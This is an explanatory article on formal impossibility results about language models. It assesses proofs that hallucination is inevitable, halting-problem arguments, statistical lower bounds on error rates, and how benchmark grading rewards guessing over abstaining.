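# How far formal impossibility results about language models reach

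## What an impossibility theorem about a language model says

An impossibility theorem is a mathematical proof that nothing of a certain kind can do a certain thing. Since about 2020, researchers have published a series of such proofs about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some concern hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. Others concern computations a model cannot carry out, or whether an advanced system can be proved safe. Researchers often draw strong conclusions from these proofs. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) conclude from a short proof that "hallucination-free LLMs [large language models] are mathematically impossible". A proof like theirs can be sound and still have little bearing on the products people use, because its relevance depends on the definitions of a model, a task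 and a failure that it uses.

### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about 3.5 English characters for the Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

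Most current models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers. They produce each token with a forward pass, which runs the input through all the layers once. The number of layers is the same however hard the next token is to work out. Several impossibility theorems start from that fact.

A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists limits of 1 million input tokens and 128,000 output tokens for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic.

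Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. Base models are not inherently good at answering questions, so developers train them further on example answers and on human rankings of competing outputs. Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning* puts the example sets at thousands to millions of examples, compared with billions of tokens for pretraining. A theorem about what pretraining does to a base model may not hold for the finished product, because the further training also teaches it, for instance, when to answer "I don't know".

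### What a system adds

Many people now use a model as part of a larger system, which can add four things to it.

When the model uses a tool, it writes a command, and ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the context window. The tool may be a calculator, a search engine or an interpreter that runs programs the model writes.

More inference time usually means a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Each token in the chain requires another forward pass, which can use the tokens generated before it. The chain's length is limited because its tokens count toward the context window, as Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains.

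External memory is a set of files or a database that persists outside the context window, where the model stores notes to read later. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its output by using its own notes.

A system can also include other agents. An agent is a model that acts, sees the result and continues in a loop. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, quotes Anthropic's advice that agents should get "ground truth" from their environment at each step, such as the output of code they have run. One agent can direct others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a lead agent that coordinates "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents".

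### Computable, undecidable, feasible

The theory behind many of the theorems dates to Turing (1936), *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, which describes an abstract machine that moves along a tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. Mathematicians accept that for any step-by-step procedure, some machine of this type can compute the same result. Turing also showed how to build a single universal machine that takes the rules of any other machine as input and imitates it. A device or programming language with that power is called Turing-complete, meaning it can run any program given enough time and memory. Python is Turing-complete if one ignores the limits of real memory, but a pocket calculator that can only add and multiply is not.

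In this theory a "problem" is a family of questions, usually an infinite one. "Do these two whole numbers share a divisor larger than 1?" is a problem with one question for each pair of numbers. It is computable, because a single program answers every question correctly and always stops. The program can use Euclid's method, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller by the remainder, and continues this way until nothing is left over. For 84 and 36 the first remainder is 12, and 12 divides 36 exactly, so the answer is yes.

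A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no single program gives the correct answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program, the detector, could always do this correctly. We could then write a second program that reads the text of any program, uses the detector to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program stops if the detector predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if the detector predicts that it will stop. The detector is wrong in both cases, so no such detector exists.

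Undecidability is a property of a whole family of questions, never of a single question in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) gives the example of a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could determine whether it would stop. Then Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, which showed that the machine runs forever.

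A computable problem can still be too hard to solve in practice. Computer scientists measure a method's running time as a function of input size, which for numbers is the count of digits. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is fast by this measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives a bound of five times the number's base-10 logarithm, so numbers of 250 binary digits (about 75 decimal digits) need fewer than 400 divisions. Factoring one such number by trial division, which tries each smaller number in turn, takes far longer. The work roughly doubles with every binary digit, and at 250 digits there are more candidates than there have been Planck times (the smallest unit of time in common use in physics) since the universe began. Theorists treat a problem as feasible when some method solves it in polynomial time,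 meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. By convention they count the steps on the slowest input of each size, so a method that is very slow by this measure may still be quick on nearly all inputs.

### Five questions to ask

Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, surveyed proofs about the power of transformers and found results that seem to contradict one another because they rest on different assumptions. A reader can identify most such assumptions by asking five questions.

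1. What object is the theorem about? It may be one forward pass, a model that writes many tokens, or a whole system. Some theorems cover every computable function from text to text, and those apply to a closed system of programs as much as to a bare model.
2. Which task must the object perform? It may be a task that people care about, or one that a mathematician built for the proof.
3. What counts as failure? The standard may be one wrong answer among infinitely many, or a high rate of error. "I don't know" may or may not count as wrong.
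4. Which resources does the theorem limit? Time, memory, training data and numerical precision are the usual ones.
5. Does it concern some inputs, most inputs or all of them?

Word order matters as well. "For every model there is a task that it fails" sounds close to "there is a task that every model fails", and the second claim is far stronger. Suppose three models attempt three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
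|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Model B | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Model C | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

Every model here fails at least one task, but each task has a model that completes it, so a system that sent each task to a suitable model would complete all three. That system is itself a new program, though, so a theorem of the form "for every model there is a task that it fails" would imply that the system fails some fourth task.

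Mohsin and colleagues base their conclusion about hallucination-free models on a theorem about lists of models, possibly infinite, that a computer can generate. For any such list, they argue, there is a computable rule for what counts as the correct answer under which every model on the list errs at least once. They build the rule from the list so that it disagrees with each model somewhere (a diagonal argument). Because the rule is computable, some program that isn't on the list follows it perfectly. The proof also doesn't show that the rule resembles the correct answers in a real subject such as geography or medicine, and their conclusion needs that further premise.

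### The case of the infinite loop

A decades-old impossibility theorem shows that no program can detect every infinite loop, but programmers find infinite loops every day. The five questions explain how both can be true.

The theorem is about a single program that always stops and always answers yes or no. It must judge every possible program, including ones that people would write only to defeat it. It fails if it gets even one program wrong or answers "unknown" even once.

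The theorem places no limit on the detector's time or on the memory of the programs it examines. Real programs have limited memory. As *A shallow dive into the depths of non-termination checking for C programs* (2024) points out, a real program has finitely many possible states, so an infinite run must eventually repeat one. A detector could in principle wait for the repetition, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so an exhaustive check of a real machine would take too long.

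The theorem guarantees that some inputs cause trouble but doesn't establish how many. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) proved that, for one common type of Turing machine, a fast method correctly decides whether a program halts for a share of programs that approaches 100% as programs get larger. This type of machine has a tape with a left end, and a randomly chosen program almost always runs off that end before it does anything interesting. The proof doesn't work for machines whose tape extends both ways. For those, they could guarantee only a share of about 13.5%, consisting of programs that contain no instruction to halt. "Most programs" therefore means nothing without a specified way to count programs, and a random program is very different from one that a person wrote.

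Practical tools use this room. In *Non-Termination Proving*, Vanegue, Villard and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on more than 100 million lines of real code. It looks for a state to which execution can return, since a program that can return once under the same conditions can do so forever. The tool found more than 30 previously unknown infinite loops and recursions, and it also raised 203 false alarms. One of the infinite loops was in MP4Box, a multimedia program. The loop advanced its counter only for four expected types of data, so it never ended if the data was of any other type.

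Language models also do well at judging whether programs terminate. For the paper *CWM* (2025), researchers built a termination test, expecting it to be hard "given its undecidability", but two models reached about 94% on it when allowed to reason. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues gave several 2025 models 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have placed second and third among the competition's specialized tools. They were worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly judged that a program could run forever, it produced a valid demonstration only 41% of the time. Accuracy also fell as programs got longer.

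The same experiment shows that results depend heavily on how failure is defined. The competition awards up to 2 points for a right answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 16 or 32 for a wrong answer. Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers per program from each model, drew ten at random and recorded "unknown" whenever the ten verdicts disagreed. Under this rule, the score of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, rose from 225 to 2,895, but the model did worse on a different measure that counts "unknown" as an error.

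A table in *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) lists the halting problem as a task where no data helps and the outcome of scaling is "Impossible". That is right if the task is to judge all programs without error, but it is plainly wrong for the programs in a verification competition.

### Expressing, learning and computing in time

Limits on language models come in three kinds, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

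A limit on expressing means that no setting of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would make it perform the task. Such a limit always applies to a particular design. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) concerns transformers that store each number with a fixed count of digits, as real ones do. Earlier proofs had often allowed more precision for longer inputs, which lets a transformer recognize strings of correctly matched brackets nested to a limited depth. The type of transformer in the paper cannot do this with fixed precision. The researchers then trained models on a range of artificial languages. The models scored 100% on longer strings for every language within the predicted limit, and kept making errors on the languages beyond it, whatever the learning rate or random starting point. Other experiments may not match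 the theory so closely, because a proof that suitable weights exist does not guarantee that training will find them.

A limit on learning means that the data lack what the learner needs, or that the learner cannot extract it with reasonable resources. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) derives upper bounds on the chance of recovering a speaker's meaning from the words alone. Mandarin speakers, for instance, often leave out a pronoun and rely on the situation to show who is meant. No amount of text lets a learner exceed these bounds. Knowing the context outside the text removes some of the remaining uncertainty, so a system that can look at the scene or ask the speaker has a better chance of recovering the meaning than a model with only the sentence.

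Limits on computing in time concern how long it takes to get an answer, even with the right program. More hardware helps, but how much depends on how fast the running time grows with the size of the input. Doubling the computing power lets trial division handle a number only about one binary digit longer in the same time.

The encryption standard AES, which Zhao uses as an example, shows that a function can be expressible by a network and quick to compute, yet hard to learn. Some large enough network could express the scrambling that AES performs under a given key, and anyone who has the key can compute it quickly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, though, no efficient method can learn it from examples of messages and their encrypted versions. Zhao notes that this limit does not apply to a learner with unlimited computing power, which could try every key. So a model trained on a billion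 such examples may be unable to encrypt a new message, but it can do so immediately if it has the key in its context window and a tool that runs code.

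## The proof that every language model must hallucinate somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design, training data or prompts. The proof is short and correct, but its definition of "hallucinate" is quite different from the ordinary meaning.

### The formal world

Xu and colleagues avoid defining truth by starting from a ground-truth function f, which assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input text. The "formal world" of f is the set of all inputs paired with their correct outputs. Any function from text to text can serve as f, so a shark is a fish in some formal worlds and a mammal in others.

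A language model, in this setting, is any computable function that gives an output for every input. The definition doesn't depend on layers or context windows, and it sets no limit on time or memory. Developers may train the model on any finite number of examples of f, and each additional example puts the model into a new state. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, in every state, its output differs from f's on at least one of the infinitely many inputs. A correct answer in different words counts as wrong, because f has only one output for each input.

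To avoid hallucinating in every world, a model would have to reach, for each ground-truth function f, some state that reproduces f perfectly. This requires training, because no fixed program could match two worlds in which the same prompt has different correct answers. The question is whether training examples can always bring a model to the state that matches its world.

### The diagonal table

Suppose four models answer four prompts:

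| | 1. Capital of France? | 2. What is 3 + 8? | 3. Symbol for gold? | 4. Is a shark a mammal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Paris** | 11 | Au | no |
| Model 2 | Paris | **12** | Au | no |
| Model 3 | Lyon | 11 | **Au** | no |
| Model 4 | Paris | 11 | Ag | **no** |
| f | Parisx | 12x | Aux | nox |

The bottom row contains each answer on the diagonal with an x added. Any other rule that always changes the text would also work. Model 1 differs from f on prompt 1, model 2 on prompt 2, and so on, so all four models hallucinate with respect to f.

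Theorem 1 makes the table infinite. It covers any set of models that a program can list one after another (a computably enumerable set), such as all models that run in polynomial time. Further training doesn't exempt a model, because each of its training states has its own row. The rows start with the first model untrained, the second model untrained, and the first model after one example, and they continue in a zigzag that eventually reaches every state of every model.

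The construction can define f from models that train on f because it fixes each answer before any model state trains on it. For example, a state that has seen the first ten prompts always comes later than row ten. The function f is also computable. To find its value on prompt 500, a program produces the model state in row 500, runs it on prompt 500 and changes the answer.

By Theorem 2, every model errs on infinitely many prompts. On the nth prompt, f now differs from the answers of the first n models, so model 1 is wrong on every prompt and model 500 is wrong on every prompt from the 500th onward. Mohsin and colleagues try to prove the same result with a formula, k mod (k+1), meant to select each model infinitely often. The theorem is true, but the formula always equals k, so their construction guarantees only one error per model.

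Theorem 3 applies the first two theorems to a list of one model. For every computable model, there is a computable function f that each of the model's states gets wrong on at least one input, and another that each state gets wrong on infinitely many inputs.

A further theorem in the paper shows why more data doesn't help. A model learns from examples how the items in a collection are ordered, then must say which of two new items comes first. The proof defines the correct order as the opposite of the model's answer, adds the new comparisons to the training examples and repeats this with the next two items. The model is therefore wrong about every new pair, even though its training data contains no errors. But the examples contain no information about the new items, so a person in the same position could only guess.

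### A task for each model, or one task for all

Theorem 3 has the form "for every model there is an f", and f differs from model to model, as stated in a footnote in the paper. Some program computes f without error, as with the rule that Mohsin and colleagues construct. Under the paper's definition that program is itself a language model, so it makes errors on some other function.

The theorem therefore rules out a single model that could learn every computable function from examples, but not a model that learns every function people need. This limit is much older than language models, and Xu and colleagues draw on E. Mark Gold's 1967 work in learning theory.

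An appendix to the paper also proves a positive theorem. For any set of functions that a program can list, a single model can learn each function in the set perfectly from a finite number of examples. The classic method is to go through the list and adopt the first function that fits all the examples so far. Each wrong function listed before the right one eventually conflicts with an example, and once they all have, the learner keeps the right function permanently. A program can list the functions computable in polynomial time, so one learner could in principle master every task that any polynomial-time model can perform, though the theorem sets no practical bound on the examples or search this would need.

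*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is a single ground truth f on which every computable model errs infinitely often. Such an f can't be computable, so no step-by-step procedure gives the "correct" answers in this world. The proof applies the diagonal argument to a list of all computable models, which exists because there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers. However, no program can produce that list. If one could, f would be computable, and the program for f would appear on the list and have to disagree with itself.

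Some restatements of the proof assume that a program can list all computable models. The proof by Mohsin and colleagues does this. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) also lists all computable models and then calls the resulting truth computable. Both theorems hold only if the list is restricted to models that a program can enumerate.

### From the formal world to real questions

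Xu and colleagues apply their theorem to real products on the single premise that "the formal world is a part of the real world". The table shows why this is not enough. Model 1 answers "Paris", which is a hallucination with respect to f because the "correct" answer is "Parisx". The theorem guarantees only that each model errs in some possible world. Like the proof by Mohsin and colleagues, it does not show that this world is the real one.

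For any model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the diagonal argument yields a real question that the model cannot answer correctly. The model is given the text of a program and asked what the program prints. The program contains a copy of the model, runs it on that same question, and prints something other than the copy's answer. The question therefore has a definite true answer, but any answer the model gives is false. Shi and colleagues offer a looser version in plain English, a request for a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of generating. Another model could answer the question about the program by running the program, and few users would ever ask that question.

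The paper also describes tasks that are too long for a fast program. A model that runs in polynomial time cannot list every string of n letters made from a and b, because there are 2^n of them. Xu and colleagues tested five models on this task between December 2023 and May 2024. GPT-4 listed every string of length six, but no model listed all 128 strings of length seven.

The theorem doesn't explain that failure. The full answer is 896 characters long, which fits easily in the models' context windows. The prompt also told the models not to respond with a script, though a short script solves the task. The theoretical limit takes effect with longer strings. At length 17 there are 131,072 strings, so even at one token each, the list would exceed the 128,000 tokens Claude Fable 5 can output.

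Another experiment asked five models to return the fifth character of a text. According to the paper's positive theorem, some model can learn this task perfectly, yet all five failed when the text had 256 characters or more, so computability was not the cause. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not explain hallucination on tasks a model can compute. These include most of what people ask about, such as a birthday or the title of a court case.

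### Longer reasoning, ensembles and tools

A model that reasons for an hour before it answers is still a program that turns a prompt into an answer. A group of models that vote is also such a program, because one program can run them all. Theorem 3 applies to both, and Xu and colleagues conclude that neither chain of thought nor an ensemble can eliminate hallucination.

However, the f on which the improved system fails is a new one. Longer reasoning may well solve the task that the original model failed, and the theorem doesn't show how many useful tasks the improvement adds. Xu and colleagues give an example of such a gain. The obvious recursive method for computing Fibonacci numbers takes exponential time, while a method that stores earlier results takes linear time. Prompting a model to use the second method can let it complete the task.

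The paper calls Theorem 3 "inapplicable" when a model gets information about f from a source other than its training examples, such as a search engine, code interpreter, calculator or database.

This concession is right for some of these tools but goes too far for others. A calculator or code interpreter is a fixed program, so a model connected to one is still a computable function from text to text. However useful the tool is, the combination will hallucinate for some new f. A search engine that people keep updating can supply facts about the actual f that nobody had when the system was built. The proof doesn't cover a system with such a source, because it requires the system's answers to be fixed before anyone chooses f.

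Shi and colleagues try to prove how much retrieval helps. In their "Oracle Escape Theorem", a model connected to an oracle makes no errors on a task where every ordinary model fails. The oracle by definition returns the correct answer to every question, and the model copies it, so the theorem applies only to a perfect source. Real search results can be missing, outdated or wrong, and a model can misread correct ones.

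### Saying "I don't know"

Xu and colleagues write, "If an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate." But under their formal definition, a model that always says "I don't know" hallucinates on nearly every question, because its output differs from the correct answer given by f.

Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on what counts as hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) counter the inevitability claim with a simple system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never produces a falsehood, yet under the formal definition it hallucinates in almost every world. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and for statistical reasons.

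A system that declines every question is useless, so the practical issue is how much it can answer without error. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, shows that computability theory limits this too. A standard formal theory of arithmetic proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest undecided. Suppose a program always stops, answers "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, and responds in any way to the rest. Its "yes" answers would then form a computable set containing every provable statement and no refutable one. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no such set exists. An error-free program that always stops must therefore decline some questions that the theory settles.

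A program that need not stop can do better by searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time. It eventually settles every statement that has either, but runs forever on the others. The limit disappears in narrower subjects such as arithmetic with addition alone, where a program can in principle answer every question correctly. Imamura describes the impossibility result as a worst-case theorem that does not estimate how often deployed models hallucinate.

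### The argument from the halting problem

In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) use a different argument to reach a stronger conclusion. They hold that every stage of a model's work, from its training data to the final fact-check, has a non-zero probability of producing a hallucination.

The paper's central argument starts from the result that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. It follows that no program can determine, for every model and prompt, whether the model will stop. From this the paper infers that a model cannot predict its own output, then that it "can generate anything at all", and finally that it can generate falsehoods.

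The proof starts from the claim that no general method can determine whether a language model will halt. This holds for idealized models with unlimited memory and output, but products always halt because they stop at a fixed output limit. The larger problem is that even if a model's output is undecidable, it doesn't follow that the model could output anything at all. For example, suppose a set of programs each carry out some computation and print "4" if it ever finishes. No general method can determine which of these programs will print something, but none of them will ever print "5".

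The paper's other arguments depend on unusual definitions. To show that training data are never complete, Banerjee and colleagues imagine a model that states that true facts exist outside its training data. They count this statement as a hallucination even if it is true, because the training data cannot verify it.

In the fact-checking argument, a hallucination is any difference, measured in single-character edits, from the output of an ideal model that responds perfectly to every prompt. The conclusion is that no fact-checker can remove all such differences in a finite number of steps. But the fact-checker is defined as a program that receives the ideal model as one of its inputs, so it could run the ideal model and return the result, which would remove every difference at once.

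Mohsin and colleagues use the halting problem to prove that any program that must always answer "halts" or "runs forever" when asked whether a program halts is wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of the correct answers for those would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem assumes a definite answer every time, so it doesn't apply to a model that may respond "unknown".

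### Infinitely many errors can be rare

A model can err on infinitely many prompts and still almost never err in use. Suzuki and colleagues illustrate this with whole numbers, where the number i has probability (1/2)^i. The number 1 has probability 1/2, the number 2 has 1/4, the number 3 has 1/8, and the total is 1. The numbers from 11 onward form an infinite set, but together they have a probability of (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. (The paper gives the probability of all numbers from m onward as (1/2)^m. With weights that add up to 1 it is (1/2)^(m−1), which makes no difference to the point.)

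With the same weights on the prompts in Theorem 2, model 11 errs about once in a thousand uses, because it is wrong only from the 11th prompt onward. Model 1 is wrong every time. Model 11 would do much worse if users preferred prompts from further down the list. The theorem includes no distribution of prompts, so it implies no error rate.

Shi and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for models that choose among outputs at random. Their proof uses a ground truth under which every output is correct except the model's most likely one. That output has a probability of at least one divided by the number of possible outputs, so the model errs at least that often on that prompt. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the guaranteed minimum error rate is one in 10^500.

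Suzuki and colleagues also prove a positive theorem. For any ground truth, even an uncomputable one, and any distribution of prompts, a learner with enough good data can make the probability of error as small as desired. Their proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every training prompt with its answer. If a user enters a stored prompt, the program returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns a blank. Very long prompts are rare, so with enough examples the program will have stored nearly every prompt that users are likely to enter.

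The number of examples that counts as "enough" in the proof grows exponentially with the length of the prompts. If the alphabet has 26 letters and a space, and 99.5% of prompts have at most 20 characters, the formula requires more than 10^34 examples for 99% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, somewhat more than 10^12. The examples must also be free of errors and come from the same distribution as the prompts users will enter.

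A better algorithm would not remove the problem in general. Suzuki and colleagues prove that for any learner and any fixed number of examples, there is a ground truth and a distribution of prompts for which the expected error rate is at least one half. They argue that future theories should therefore make assumptions about the structure of natural language, which real models exploit and Rote Memorizer ignores.

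*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects to the assumption that training data represent the conditions in which a model is used, because the world changes and past data cannot guarantee correct answers about the future. This criticism of the positive theorem is fair, but it does not support the diagonal proof. An error about who won last week's election, for example, comes from old data, and a search tool can correct it.

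Rote Memorizer is also poor evidence that real models can become reliable, since it cannot answer any question it hasn't seen. Its success also depends on what counts as failure, because if a blank counts as declining to answer, the program never hallucinates, however little correct data it has. The useful part of the reply is the simpler point about infinite sets, which holds without the program or its enormous data set. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, including the computation it requires, and not the diagonal argument. That follows, because the diagonal argument gives no reason to expect errors on the prompts people actually use.

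## The statistical lower bound on hallucination

Unlike the diagonal argument, a statistical argument implies an error rate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a base model that closely matches its training text will get certain facts wrong at a rate of about the fraction of such facts that appear only once in that text. They add that the result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because later training can change the behavior the proof relies on.

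### Facts that appear only once

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One example in the paper is what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Birthdays are also arbitrary, since knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next one. But 17 < 252,395 follows from a rule that a model can learn, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors on such comparisons.

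If a training set is drawn at random from a source of true statements of an arbitrary kind, the missing mass is the probability that the source's next statement will be a fact absent from the training set. Alan Turing devised a method, published by I. J. Good in 1953, that estimates this probability as the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. The method works because a statement removed at random from the training set is new to the remaining statements only if its fact appeared once, so the share of such statements estimates how often a fresh draw is new.

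The bound also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to text generation by grouping facts according to the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if each group is as common in the model's output as in the source.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a training set give birthdays that appear only once. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then give birthdays the model has never seen, and a calibrated model must produce unseen birthdays at about the same rate. For each person, it has 365 dates to choose from and no evidence for any of them, so 364 out of 365 choices are false, and its error rate on birthdays is about 19.9%.

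The exact theorem subtracts three terms from the 20%. With 99% confidence,

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The proof also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and has the same expected frequency, given the training data.

Each true birthday has 364 false alternatives, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which makes the bound useless for birthdays at this confidence level. The bound is useful for facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when. A later theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, replaces the term with 2/364. If 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear once, the newer theorem's lower bound on the error rate is about 8% with a million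 examples and 18% with 100 million, minus any miscalibration.

In general, this bound cannot be made much stronger. Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model whose error rate is at most the share of facts seen only once in training. The model usually repeats a fact from its training data and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random.

The theorem gives no reason to expect hallucinations about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also usually appear in several places, such as library indexes and their authors' web pages. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for models to invent references, although these are among the best-known hallucinations. They suggest that the cause may be limited model capacity, which their theorem does not cover.

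### Generating an answer and judging one

Kalai and colleagues later derived a more general bound by comparing two tasks, producing a valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. The version in the journal Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, states it as

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- **err** is the probability that the model generates an error.
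- **V** is the set of valid texts and **E** the set of plausible but erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- **err_iiv** is the model's error rate on a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half the test items come from the training distribution, which contains only valid texts, and half are random members of E. The model counts as judging an item valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|.
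- **δ** measures miscalibration at that one threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

For example, suppose the source states the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is one in 364,000. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and gives them 80% of its probability. It spreads the other 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the remaining 200 people, so each gets one part in 365,000. This is just below the threshold, so the 200 true statements the model never saw are misclassified as false. They make up 20% of the source and therefore 10% of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The term |V|/|E| is about 0.3%, and δ is zero because the 800 known birthdays have a total probability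 of 80% in both distributions. The bound is 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. The model generates each false text above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that text's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. Below the threshold, the misjudged texts are the valid ones. The total probability the model gives to texts below the threshold falls short of the source's by at most δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each receives no more than 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest.

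The bound is only informative if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. The usual pretraining objective rewards a model for giving high probability to real text. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its score. A fully optimized model that is flexible enough to make this adjustment therefore has a δ near zero. This is a weak requirement, since a model that gives every text the same probability also meets it.

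### Abstention, further training and search

The inequality holds for every language model, including a finished product, as long as the source contains no errors. The sizes of the inequality's terms change after pretraining.

Suppose the model in the example learns to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing the 200 unseen birthdays. It then gives all of its probability to texts above the threshold, which are the 800 known birthdays and the abstention. If the source never abstains, it gives those texts only 80% of its probability, so δ rises to 20 percentage points. The lower bound falls below zero, and the model makes no errors, but it no longer imitates the source, which states one of the 200 unseen birthdays 20% of the time.

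Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not have the same effect. A base model learns how often the writers abstained, which has little to do with whether the model itself can answer correctly. In the theorem for arbitrary facts, the bound holds however many abstentions the training data contains.

Further training can make a model's output match its source text less closely, because developers can reward the model for something other than matching text. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found it well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, results that Kalai and Vempala reprint.

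Looking a fact up lowers a different term, err_iiv. Once a reliable page with the birthday is in the context window, the fact is no longer arbitrary, and the model can give the right date a high probability and the other 364 a low one. The bound then falls too. Kalai and Vempala similarly argue that there is no clear statistical reason for mistakes in summaries and translations if a program can check the output against the source text and filter them out.

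These cases support the view that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and the theorem covers only base models that are well calibrated and face facts without a pattern. Hallucination is avoidable in a finished model, but that does not mean it is easy to avoid. A system that answers only from a database can easily check whether the answer is there, while a language model has to distinguish a fact it has learned from a likely guess.

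### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models for encouraging them to guess rather than abstain. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

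Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it makes almost three times as many errors. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answers, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. If each error subtracted a point, both models would score below a program that always says "I don't know".

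Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above L/(1+L). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. In their 2026 rerun of SimpleQA without an open rubric, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions and o4-mini on 20.6%. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had ranked second without the rubric because it was cautious about guessing.

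In February 2026 they also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty, and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, safeguard | Wrong, safeguard |
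|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

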